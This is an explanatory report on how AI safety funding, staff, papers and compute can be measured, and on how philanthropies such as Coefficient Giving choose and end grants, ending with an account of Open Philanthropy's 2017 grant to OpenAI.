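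### One ratio under three definitions

Subject to those warnings, the ratio for 2025 is 0.32%, or $1 for safety for every $310 invested in generative AI. This is Coefficient Giving's $351 million divided by the $109 billion invested.

A narrower definition counts only technical research on making models safe. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reported $157 million for technical AI safety in 2025, across more than 200 grants. Under this definition, the ratio is 0.14%, or $1 for every $694. A broad definition would include the foundation's $65 million of biosecurity grants, because help with making a biological weapon is one of the harms people fear most from AI. The ratio then rises to 0.38%.

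The choice of denominator matters far more. Safety spending could be compared with what labs spend on compute for research and development, instead of with everything investors put in. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on this compute in 2025. OpenAI's total compute budget that year was about $17 billion, and roughly half went to research and development. The two labs' combined spending on research and development compute was therefore about $12.4 billion.

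| What counts as safety | Coefficient Giving's commitments in 2025 | Compared with investment in generative AI ($109 billion) | Compared with two labs' research compute ($12.4 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research | $157 million | 0.14% | 1.3% |
| Also security and fieldbuilding | $351 million | 0.32% | 2.8% |
| Also biosecurity | $416 million | 0.38% | 3.4% |

A speaker could quote 0.14% to alarm an audience or 3.4% to calm it, using one foundation's grants from the same year in either case. None of the six figures is a true share, because the grants in the numerator are not part of the money in the denominator. All six also leave out labs' own spending on safety.

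The measured growth rate also depends on the definition. The foundation's technical grants more than tripled between 2024 and 2025, from $46 million to $157 million, while the wider category doubled.

Even rapid growth in grants may not raise the ratio of grants to investment. If investors put as much into generative AI in the second half of 2026 as in the first, the year's total will be about $435 billion. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion would then be 0.23% of that total, down from 0.32% in 2025, although its grants had nearly tripled.

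### Staff

Counting people avoids some of the problems with measuring money. This involves listing the organisations that do safety research, counting the people who work on it from staff pages and professional profiles, converting part-timers into full-time equivalents, and dividing the total by the number of AI researchers. By a rough count of this kind, about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, about 600 of them on technical research. The rest worked on policy, training and similar work, so a broad definition of safety work gives nearly twice the number that a narrow one does.

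Outsiders can only guess how many people inside AI labs work on safety. Estimates from around 2023 put the number of safety researchers at 10 to 40 of Anthropic's 164 employees (6% to 24%) and 5 to 20 of OpenAI's 1,268 (0.4% to 1.6%). The upper end of each range is four times the lower because a staff list doesn't show who works on safety. Someone who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests may be on a product team, and someone on the safety team may spend half the week getting the next model ready for release.

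Analysts have estimated safety spending by multiplying the size of the team by the average salary, then doubling the result to cover offices, taxes and computers. For four companies, including Google DeepMind, this gave about $32 million a year, in a range of $19 million to $54 million. The doubling was based on the tax returns of two non-profits, whose total costs were 1.6 and 3.3 times their wages. It was a crude rule for labs even then, and it is of little use now. Coefficient Giving says some people it tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a large AI company, and a lab's researchers use far more compute than a small charity's.

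Headcounts show where the field's people come from. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, began with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It now runs several groups a year, each with around 100 fellows, and reports that over 80% of its former participants work full-time in AI safety and security. If that is right, this one programme must have trained a considerable part of the field.

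A newer difficulty is that AI systems do some of the research. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it might "imminently" reach the threshold its safety policy sets for dramatically faster progress because of AI (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A safety team of ten with thousands of AI agents could do more than a team of fifty without them, but headcounts leave out the agents, which appear in the compute bill instead.

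### Papers

Safety's share of AI research can be estimated by counting the safety papers in a collection of AI papers and dividing by the total. This is easy to do, and anyone can repeat it. The best-known result comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, which reported in 2024 that safety made up about 2% of AI research. It used software trained to identify safety papers from their titles and abstracts, and found roughly 30,000 published between 2017 and 2022.

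Software can sort far more papers than people could read, but it applies whatever definition of safety its makers gave it. It might count an abstract on making image recognition reliable in fog as safety research, while someone worried about models that deceive their developers would consider it ordinary engineering. The figure is also old, since its data end in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out.

Newer keyword counts of safety papers depend heavily on whether they include reinforcement learning from human feedback. Preprints on interpretability, with search terms chosen to leave out general machine learning, rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025. Preprints on reinforcement learning from human feedback rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, because this safety technique became a standard way of building products. Including them more than triples the 2025 total, from 657 to about 2,400,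 less any papers that fall under both topics.

Keywords can also be too broad. The word "interpretability" by itself picks up almost all of general machine learning, so a careful count needs narrower terms.

Counting published papers could also greatly overstate safety's share of the research labs do. A lab has commercial reasons to keep a better training method secret and fewer reasons to hide a safety result, which may even improve its reputation. A count also gives the same weight to a paper that took one student a month as to one that used $20 million of compute.

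### Compute

Compute is probably the best single measure of a lab's priorities, since every team wants more of it and the lab has to choose who gets it. A lab could measure the share that goes to safety by recording the chip-hours each job used, labelling each job by purpose, and adding up the hours for each label. Outsiders have to work from financial accounts, which are in dollars and group spending by accounting category rather than research purpose.

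Research and development takes a large part of the compute at every developer for which figures exist. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference (running finished models), which puts research and development at about 60% of the total. This estimate is approximate because it relies on press reports of the company's own projections. For two Chinese developers, Epoch used their share-listing documents instead. The same calculation gives 79% for MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025 and 95% for Z.ai in the first six. Epoch's breakdown does not list safety separately for any of the three.

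In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, used Anthropic's 2026 accounts to calculate how much of its compute did not go to paying customers. Paying customers accounted for at most 38% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026, so at least 73% in that half-year went elsewhere.

Sacra, which analyses private companies, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense at $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, including $9.9 billion in the third quarter, which leaves $8.9 billion for the first half. On Gan's reading, at most $2.4 billion of that first-half expense went to serving paying customers and at least $6.5 billion went to everything else: training new models, running experiments, serving free Claude users, and supporting Anthropic's own staff. The $6.5 billion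 includes safety research, but the accounts don't show whether its share is close to zero or very large.

Anthropic's research budget doesn't show how much goes to safety either. R&D World reported research and development expenses of $9.74 billion for the same six months, but that figure isn't split between safety and capability. It must also include a lot besides compute, such as salaries, because it is more than the company's whole compute bill.

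Even if the split were public, people would still disagree about what counts as safety. A lab with 100 units of compute might use two for interpretability and tests of whether models deceive people, four for training a new model to refuse dangerous requests, and three for a second model that screens customers' messages for signs of misuse. Its safety share would be 2% if only dedicated research counts, 6% if the training also counts, and 9% if the screening does too. The lab might also record the screening as a cost of serving customers, which would put it outside Gan's 73%.

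Spending is also an unreliable measure of compute use. Rijo reported that $5.0 billion of Anthropic's compute in the third quarter was under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than comparable compute bought years ahead. That was about half of the quarter's compute spending. If the short-term compute cost twice as much as the rest and the lab used all of it for customers, customers would account for 51% of the spending but only 34% of the computing. The spending figures would then understate the share of compute used for everything else, including safety.

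Two labs with identical safety teams could report different safety shares because of how they account for sales through cloud companies. Companies such as Amazon sell access to both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic books all the revenue from these sales and pays for the computing capacity, whereas OpenAI accounts for them differently. The developer may be unable to move that capacity to research.

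The size of a lab's training runs is also a poor guide to how much compute it uses for research. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. Epoch AI also finds that the leading labs probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so the same safety research would be a much smaller share of the world's total than of the labs'.

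Small errors in these figures can change where a lab should find extra compute for safety. Gan's mathematical model considers a lab that must get it by either serving customers less or slowing capability research. Under Gan's standard assumptions, the lab should take the compute from capability research once research exceeds 64% of total compute, however much compute customers could use later. The figure from Anthropic's accounts is 73%. Gan acknowledges that this includes free users and internal use, and that if those took more than nine percentage points, the true research share might be below 64% and the conclusion could change.

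Labs may well do more safety research than all the philanthropies together. If Anthropic had used 1% of its compute for safety in the first half of 2026, that compute would have cost $89 million, and 5% would have cost $447 million. Over a full year, 1% would come to nearly $180 million, which is more than the $157 million Coefficient Giving gave in technical grants in 2025. So the grant databases, though they are the most carefully documented source, could be missing most of what they are supposed to measure.

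### Where the familiar numbers come from

Several percentages circulate in arguments about AI safety, and most of them are not measurements of spending.

The 2% figure was measured from papers published up to 2022. The range of 1–3% of publications that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues quoted in a 2024 *Science* article appears to come from the same data. Neither figure measures money, staff or compute, so neither should be quoted as the share that labs spend on safety.

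Gan records that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote, over four years, 20% of the compute it had secured by then to controlling AI systems much more capable than people. The company disbanded the team responsible in May 2024. Because the pledge covered only existing compute, even a lab that kept such a promise would devote a smaller share of its total to safety as it acquired more. If its compute tripled, a fifth of the old amount would be less than 7% of the new. OpenAI's planned spending on compute for 2026 was about three times its budget for 2025.

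Bengio and colleagues recommended that at least one third of AI research budgets go to safety and ethical use, a wider category than safety research as most funders define it.

To make the calculation possible, Gan's model assumes that 5% of compute initially goes to safety research, 50% to capability research and 45% to serving customers. Because these assumptions appear beside real numbers from Anthropic's accounts, a hurried reader could easily mistake the 5% for a real number too.

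In the 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put spending on safety at $10 million to $50 million a year, compared with billions for capability. That range was reasonable at the time, but Coefficient Giving alone now commits more than $50 million in an average month.

No published accounts support claims that labs spend 1%, 2%, or any other particular share of their compute on safety, though such claims may be true. A trustee or legislator who hears one should ask which lab and year it refers to, and who did the counting.

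### Whether a low share is too low

Even if an auditor established that a lab used 1% of its compute for safety research, that figure alone would not show that safety was underfunded.

The right share of money and compute for safety depends on the mix of safety research being done. Some of it is cheap because it studies things someone else has already paid for. A team that tests whether a model will deceive its users doesn't have to train the model. The training run may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars and the tests one million, and spending a hundred times as much on the tests might reveal very little more. Other safety research, such as retraining a large model in several ways to see which makes it more honest, costs about as much as capability research.

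A better test is what the next million dollars would achieve in each kind of research. Coefficient Giving has long tried to allocate its money so that an extra dollar does about as much good in one of its funds as in another. In March 2026 the foundation said that funding fell well short of the opportunities across all the areas it works in. Its technical safety grants had just tripled in a year, which suggests that the field could use much more than it had been getting. But later in the year the foundation said that staff time was the main thing preventing it from doing more, and that there were more promising projects than people to work on them. If so, extra money would achieve most where it trained researchers or hired people to assess proposals, and a funder that only doubled its budget might achieve less than it hoped. The foundation has an interest in the field's growth, but it had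 no obvious reason to play down the need for money.

The size of the danger matters as well, as Gan's model shows. In one version, a lab that keeps 5% of its compute in safety research has a 75% chance of catastrophically losing control of its AI. A plan that starts with more than a third of compute in safety and then tapers back to 5% cuts that chance to 51%. In another version, the chance is 5% without the plan and 2.6% with the same kind of plan. The plan's starting safety share and its cost to customers are the same in both versions. The first lab is badly short of safety research and would still be in great danger after devoting several times as much compute to it. It is much less clear whether the second lab should impose the same cost on customers to reduce its risk by 2.4 percentage points.

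## How far funding changes what researchers study

A funder that wants more safety research won't get it by paying people who would have done the same work with someone else's money.

Suppose a foundation offers $10 million for research on whether AI models deceive their users. One applicant has already published three papers on deception. Funding that applicant is selection, because the funder picks someone who already agrees with it. Another applicant has always worked on machine translation and switches to deception to get the grant, which is redirection. A third has wanted for years to run an experiment on deception that needs 500 chips, and the grant makes it possible. This is capacity, because the money changes what the researcher can do but not what they want to study. A list of grants would not distinguish these three cases.

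### The price of a new topic

The best causal evidence on how far funding redirects researchers comes from medicine. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly lets scientists propose whatever they like, but it also issues targeted calls, which set aside money for a subject the agency has chosen. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) examines how much extra money it takes to get scientists to answer a call that is further from their usual work.

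Software scored how similar the text of each call was to each scientist's earlier papers, giving rare terms more weight than common ones. Myers then matched about 140,000 scientists with the calls, which made 20.2 million pairs, and checked who had applied to which calls. Scientists applied in about 5.5 of every 10,000 pairs. A statistical model estimated how the chance of applying rose with similarity and with the money on offer. It compared each scientist's responses to different calls and adjusted for the number of competitors each scientist could expect, since calls that offer more money attract more applicants.

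The similarity between a scientist's work and a funding call affected the chance of an application much more than the amount of money did. In one version of the model, raising similarity by one standard deviation (a measure of how spread out values are) increased that chance by 17.5 in 10,000, while a one-standard-deviation increase in money raised it by 4.1 in 10,000. The effect of similarity was strongest among scientists whose work already fitted a call almost exactly. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

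According to a working-paper abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), it took a fourfold increase in expected funding, or an extra $1 million a year, to move a scientist one standard deviation away from earlier work. The published paper's abstract describes the amount only as substantial, so the dollar figure is best treated as rough.

Projects one standard deviation apart are still close in topic. For a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys, Myers picks three possible next projects with that spacing, all of which most people would call virology: a dengue vaccine trial in the same species, a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV, and a new method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses.

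The NIH did not choose the subjects of its targeted calls at random, which could bias the estimate in either direction. Its staff told Myers that they use these calls to fill gaps where they had no active grants. If scientists avoided those subjects for other reasons, such as poor prospects of a result, the model would count some of that reluctance as an effect of distance and make redirection look more expensive than it is. Members of Congress also ask for research on particular diseases, often after lobbying. Those diseases tend to offer good scientific opportunities, which would make redirection look cheaper than it is.

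AI researchers may also be easier to move to a new topic than virologists. A virologist who changes topics may need new laboratory equipment, and a single piece often costs more than $100,000. An AI researcher who switches from studying machine translation to studying deception by AI models can keep the same chips and much of the same code. However, some AI researchers can turn down a grant and join a company that pays millions of dollars a year, an option few virologists have.

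### Whether the change lasts

A successful application shows that a scientist was willing to promise something new, but it doesn't show what the scientist does afterwards. ACSH, a health-science website, reported from Myers's working paper that targeted grants increased publications by 16% to 24%, but that many winners went back to their old interests when the funding ended.

*Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compared large European Union and NIH programmes, examining both the descriptions of funded projects and the papers that came out of them. It found a similar gap between promise and result, since the programmes clearly changed the projects but changed the papers less.

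In *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice*, a survey across several countries, many researchers said they tailored their topics and methods to what they thought would win funding. One medical researcher described large proposals written to generate income, a small fraction of which then paid for the basic research the applicant cared about. A researcher interviewed for *How scientists interpret and address funding criteria* said, "You position yourself where the funding is." These comments show that funding sometimes changes what researchers study and sometimes only what they propose, but not how often each happens.

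Researchers who change fields also have a reason to return to their old one, because their new work tends to have less impact. Times Higher Education's *Scientists face ‘pivot penalty’ for changing research focus* described an analysis of more than 25 million papers over 45 years, in which the impact of new work fell steeply the further researchers had moved from their previous subject. Those who switched to Covid-19 were 61% less likely to produce a highly cited paper. A reviewer, in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but thought the study gave too little attention to the benefits of switching and to other explanations, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals want. Even so, a safety funder shouldn't expect researchers' first papers in the new field to be as good as their last ones in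 the old field.

Larger or longer grants alone seem to do little to change how researchers work. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked professors at the 150 US universities with the most research funding to imagine an unexpected grant of random size and length, which they could spend on any project. Changing its size or length by a realistic 15% to 30% changed their chance of choosing a given strategy, such as riskier projects, by only one or two percentage points. It made no difference to how much effort they would put into accuracy and reliability. Myers and Tham concluded that a grant's design mainly affects who applies for it.

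Selection may serve funders better than the deception example suggests. According to the published version of Myers's paper, the extra cost of targeted research may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue targeted grants. A funder that attracts strong researchers already leaning towards its subject may get more for its money than one that pays reluctant researchers to pretend.

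### When the money stops

Even a researcher with a settled interest needs money to pursue it. *Science, Interrupted* followed NIH-funded laboratories whose grants were renewed late. Over a two-year period around the delay, the laboratories cut spending by more than 20% in an average month, and by more than 90% at the lowest point. Most of the cut was in payments to employees. Laboratories with other grants cut less.

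A laboratory shrinks when its money is late. This is much better evidence that funding affects a laboratory's capacity than a comparison between rich and poor laboratories would be, because it tracks the same laboratory. But it concerns the amount of research, not its subject. If funding runs out for only one subject, that subject loses staff while neighbouring subjects keep theirs, and the research agenda shifts even though no scientist has changed their mind. Safety groups that rely on a few donors are especially vulnerable to such a loss of funding.

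### Industry's money and machines

No study has measured how much money it takes to change what AI researchers work on, as Myers did for medicine. Most of the AI literature describes who has the resources but not how this affects the research.

In the standard account, published in *Science* in 2023, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson argued that companies had come to dominate both the inputs of AI research (people, data and compute) and its outputs. Industry's share of the largest models, for example, rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone.

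More recent figures show little sign of a reversal. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024 and that Epoch AI found none that originated in academia. "Notable" is a broader category than "largest", so the lower percentage doesn't mean universities are catching up.

Companies also pay academics directly. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla looked at AI faculty at four leading universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had at some point received money from large technology companies. The share of papers with industry funding is much smaller. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that it rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 9% in 2022 at top AI conferences, and that public and non-profit bodies were still the main funders.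 Industry funding had declined after 2020, possibly because companies were publishing less at these conferences.

Companies have much more control over compute than over grants. A 2024 survey cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* found that a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) at a time, and that 85% had no budget to rent more from a cloud company. Meanwhile, the compute used to train notable models was doubling about every five months. The main American attempt to help, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource pilot, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

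Four GPUs may be enough to publish research on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that the median accepted paper used four, while the mean was 46 because a few projects used very large numbers. Institutions with more total computing power tended to publish more papers and get more citations, but some highly cited work came from places with little. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title by studying papers from leading conferences in language processing.

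At least two things could explain why papers use about as many GPUs as academics have. Most good questions may need only four GPUs, or researchers may have learned not to ask questions that need more. If the second explanation is right, a study of published papers can't detect the missing research. That possibility is worrying for safety, because four GPUs are too few for compute-intensive safety research, such as retraining a large model in several ways.

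### What would separate the three mechanisms

Grant totals and paper counts don't show whether a funder chose people who were already doing the work it wanted, led researchers to change topics, or enabled them to do more of the work they had already chosen. To tell these apart, a funder would need to keep reviewers' scores for both successful and rejected applicants and track what both groups published over the next few years. Applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff should be similar in most other ways, so a difference in what they later publish is probably due to the money.

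| Mechanism | What the records would show | Closest evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Winners were working on the topic before the grant, and narrow losers carry on with it at about the same rate | Myers and Tham, from hypothetical grants |
| Redirection | Winners move towards the topic, narrow losers don't, and the winners stay after the grant ends | Myers, from decisions to apply |
| Capacity | Winners and narrow losers keep the same interests, but the winners run larger or more projects | *Science, Interrupted*, from late renewals |

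None of the AI studies identifies any of the three. The link between computing power and citations could mean that more chips lead to better papers, but successful laboratories also find it easier to get chips. The cleanest test would be a lottery, in which a programme with twice as many qualified applicants as it can supply draws names at random, then compares what applicants with and without the compute worked on. This would cost almost nothing beyond the compute the programme was already giving away.

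### The comparison with tobacco

*The Grey Hoodie Project*, by Abdalla and Abdalla, compares large technology companies with the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing research on smoking. It recounts how tobacco companies steered money away from the health effects of tobacco and towards the basic science of cancer. This didn't require faking results, because research on how cells become cancerous is legitimate but threatens a cigarette company much less than research on how cigarettes cause cancer. The companies also threatened to buy advertisements attacking unwelcome studies, and worked with politicians to have Congress block public funding for Stanton Glantz, a scientist who opposed them.

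The closest parallel in AI is a bias in safety research. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, corporate research concentrates on work before a model's release, such as testing and alignment (getting models to behave as their developers intend), and pays less attention to problems after release, such as biased decisions. Research before release often improves the product, while research after release is more likely to embarrass the company that sold it.

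Differences in access to models could also explain this pattern. Only the developer has a model before its release, so companies are the obvious ones to study it at that stage, while anyone can study a product already on sale. To show that funding caused the pattern, a study would have to compare academics with the same access to models but different funders.

The tobacco analogy is weaker in other respects. Tobacco companies had almost nothing to gain from a thorough study of smoking and lung cancer, whereas AI companies benefit from much safety research because customers want models that follow instructions and don't leak their data. AI companies will therefore probably favour some kinds of safety research over others rather than oppose it in general. The AI studies count papers, grants and chips, so they wouldn't detect any pressure on researchers like the attacks on Glantz.

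Defenders of industry funding reply that without it there would be less research, not purer research. They argue that companies pay for students and machines that universities could not otherwise afford, and that academics still choose their own questions and can publish results the donor dislikes. They can also point out that a professor who takes a company's money may already have been interested in its problems, so the link between funding and topic could be entirely due to selection. Myers and Tham's experiment can't settle this, because it varied the size and length of the grant, not who was paying or whether the professor hoped for another one.

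Citation patterns suggest that industry funding influences research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* found that, besides being cited more, these papers cited more similarly funded work and more recent publications. But the researchers whom companies choose to fund might write such papers anyway.

The comparison with tobacco is a good reason to make academics disclose their funding and to keep public money available for questions that companies would rather avoid. It doesn't show that companies have distorted AI research to nearly the same degree. Companies fund 9% of conference papers but build nearly all notable models, so their control over compute is probably a greater danger to independent research than their funding.

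### What it might cost to move 100 researchers

About 600 people worked on technical safety research in 2025, so another 100 would be a noticeable addition. The estimate below is for 100 researchers who would not otherwise have worked on safety and who stay after their first grant ends. If *s* is the share of recipients who would have come anyway and *k* is the share of the rest who stay, then:

Cost = 100 × payment per person ÷ ((1 − *s*) × *k*)

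The payments to established researchers are based on Myers's figures. If a fourfold increase in funding is worth an extra $1 million a year, ordinary funding is about $333,000 a year. Assuming that equal moves multiply the required funding by the same factor, a move of half a standard deviation would take a doubling, or about an extra $333,000 a year. The payment to a new researcher is the median grant in Myers and Tham's data, $300,000 over three years.

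| Route | Payment per person | Would have come anyway (*s*) | Stay (*k*) | Cost of 100 lasting additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New researchers on ordinary grants | $300,000 over three years | 50% | 80% | $75 million |
| Established researchers half a standard deviation away | $1.33 million extra over four years | 50% | 50% | $533 million |
| Established researchers one standard deviation away | $4 million extra over four years | 20% | 50% | $1 billion |

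The values of *s* are guesses that reflect the likelihood that people whose work is already close to safety would have moved into it without being paid to. This makes funding the cheaper established researchers less cost-effective than it looks. The 80% is based on the share of former MATS participants who, according to the training programme, now work full-time in the field. The 50% is an interpretation of "many" in the report that many NIH scientists returned to their old interests.

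For the established researchers, the table also assumes that someone else continues to provide their ordinary funding. If the safety funder had to provide that too, the totals would rise to about $1.07 billion and $1.33 billion. Both figures are too low in that prices have risen since the NIH awarded the grants Myers studied, between 2002 and 2009, but cheaper equipment in AI may make them too high.

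Nobody knows how many standard deviations separate capability research from safety research. Moving a researcher two standard deviations would take an extra $2 million a year if the price rises linearly, or $5 million if each standard deviation multiplies funding by four. Small incentives are unlikely to move researchers that far. NIH grants for changing fields offer $40,000, which is 4% of Myers's price for a single year, according to a scientist in the Good Science Project's *A Top Scientist's Ideas as to NIH*. The scientist complained that this is too little to make established scientists truly leave a field, since they often hold grants worth millions.

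Funding new researchers is clearly the cheapest option, even if the guesses are several times too high or too low. But a funder would have to support 250 of them to gain 100, and each would need a supervisor. The funder may therefore also have to pay the higher price for a few experienced researchers who can supervise.

None of these totals includes much compute. If renting a GPU costs $2.50 an hour, giving each of the 100 researchers four GPUs all year would cost about $9 million. Giving each of them 64 would cost $140 million a year, or $420 million over three years, which is more than five times the cost of recruiting them as new researchers. If a funder pays only for the researchers, they may choose questions they can study with four GPUs.

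## How philanthropies choose what to fund

A foundation that pays for 250 new safety researchers still has to decide what they should work on. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its staff's research and relatively few through applications. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, asks part-time evaluators to choose grants. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Wendy Schmidt and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, announces topics and invites academics to compete for grants. The OpenAI Foundation was still recruiting staff in August 2026.

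### Which risks count

The Survival and Flourishing Fund pays mostly for work on extreme risks. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits on AI development, certificates for data centres and off-switches, so he wants to pay for restrictions on AI as well as research. Coefficient Giving funds a wider range of work. In 2026 it offered $10–30 million for work on how advanced AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation funds a still wider range. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 American non-profits in community services, the arts and local journalism, an average of about $307,000 each.

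Funders who concentrate on extreme risks usually defend the choice by multiplying a small chance by a very large benefit. Open Philanthropy (2017), now called Coefficient Giving, wrote that it would generally invest a lot for a fairly small chance of a very large impact.

Suppose a $10 million project has a 1% chance of preventing a disaster that would kill a million people. On average, it saves 10,000 lives. If malaria nets save one life for every $5,000, the same money would save 2,000 lives, so the project looks five times better. But if its chance of success is 0.1%, it saves 1,000 lives on average and the nets are twice as good. Nobody can measure the difference between 1% and 0.1% for a disaster that has never happened, so the choice depends on the funder's judgement.

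### Work that nobody else would pay for

A funder also has to ask whether the research would happen without its money. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced more than $125 million for public health data. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) argued in *Public Data for Health* that some valuable datasets may never exist because no single institution has enough incentive or capacity to pay for them. One of the first grants will pay for open data on how the body absorbs small molecules, which could help drug developers avoid failures. Coefficient Giving's call on health and wellbeing excluded new AI tools for particular health problems, which companies often have a commercial reason to build.

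Safety research that the labs also want is harder to judge. Schmidt Sciences offered $300,000 to $1 million per project in 2026 for ways to detect and steer deceptive behaviour in language models, according to Ohio State's *Event Recap*. Labs have their own reasons to study deception, so some of this work might have happened without the foundation. But labs can keep their results private. Academics usually publish, so a grant may be worthwhile even if it pays for an experiment that a lab has already done in private.

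These grants can't fund experiments as large as a lab's biggest. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, $1 million would rent about 46 GPUs for a year and leave nothing for salaries.

### How much capability spillover to accept

Almost any insight into how models work could help someone build a better one, so a funder that rejected all research with that potential would have very little left to fund.

A simple calculation shows how much a project might speed up capability research and still be acceptable. Suppose dangerous AI is 36 months away, and a project would make all safety research 5% faster and all capability research 1% faster. Dangerous AI would then arrive in 36 ÷ 1.01, or 35.6, months. In that time safety researchers would do as much as they would have done in 37.4 months at their old speed, a gain of 1.4 months of work. If the project instead made capability research 6% faster, they would have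 only 34 months and would do 35.7 months of work, slightly less than without the project.

No single grant has effects this large, but the same rule applies to smaller effects. A project helps if it speeds up safety research by a larger percentage than capability research. The harm is smaller if a lab would have found the same capability improvement a few months later. The calculation also leaves out the benefits of more capable AI and the fact that some safety work requires advanced models. Someone who gives weight to either would accept more spillover.

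Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, described a looser version of this test on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said the foundation wanted grants whose expected benefits outweighed their harms. It was somewhat cautious about harms but did not try to avoid them at all costs.

Schmidt Sciences directly funds capability research. Alongside its interpretability grants, it offered $50,000 to $750,000 for research on hardware alternatives to GPUs. Anyone judging its effect on the research agenda would have to consider both programmes.

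### How many approaches to back

Since nobody knows which kind of safety research will work, a funder can spread its money across several kinds. If five approaches each have an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. But if all five depend on the same assumption and it is wrong, they all fail.

Committees tend to choose projects that nobody dislikes, and these may resemble one another. The Survival and Flourishing Fund tries to avoid this by favouring projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable. Each evaluator estimates how valuable extra money would be to each applicant, and software turns the estimates into a trial allocation, which the evaluators discuss and revise.

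Five evaluators might give one project scores of 9, 2, 2, 2 and 2 out of 10, and another project 4 each. A committee that averaged the scores would choose the second project, by 4 to 3.4. If each evaluator controlled a fifth of the money, the first project would probably get some of it. But the four who scored it low may have seen a real danger that the enthusiast missed. A funder could let one enthusiast approve an ordinary project but require wider agreement when a project might do serious harm.

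### When to stop

A funder may want to stop funding a project because the work has failed, because another funder has taken over, or because the money would now do more good elsewhere. The funder can recognise these situations more easily if it has written down in advance what it hopes to see. Grantees need time to adjust, since laboratories cut spending sharply when a renewal is even a few months late.

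The funder's share of the grantee's budget also matters. Open Philanthropy wrote that it often hesitated to provide too large a share of an organisation's money. A funder that provides 20% can leave without closing the organisation, but its threat to leave is weaker than that of a funder that provides 80%. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives money in rounds, so a group that wants more has to compete again.

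### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a three-year grant of $30 million to OpenAI, then a small non-profit. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research. The foundation instead proposed that OpenAI could spend the money on whatever it liked, and that Karnofsky would join its board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance.

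The foundation wanted to be close to one of the few organisations that might build AI powerful enough to transform the world. It thought that if such AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than from how OpenAI spent the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for research on alignment, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research.

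The foundation also disclosed close personal ties. It had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind largely on the advice of its technical advisers, two of whom, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI. Both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The foundation knew that most of OpenAI's work was capability research, but it did not discuss in its published reasons whether the grant might speed up that work.

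Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI was very large for the field. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counted it as bigger than all the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. Later that year the foundation gave $3.75 million over three years to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, 2017). At that rate, $30 million would have supported the institute for 24 years. The grant was also large for OpenAI. At $10 million a year, it equaled almost a third of the roughly $32 million OpenAI spent in 2017.

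At first the seat gave Karnofsky a strong position. By early 2018 he was one of four directors, as OpenAI announced when Elon Musk left the board. But in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company and raised $1 billion from Microsoft. When the foundation's three-year grant ended, offering to renew its $10 million a year, or threatening not to, would have made little difference to OpenAI.

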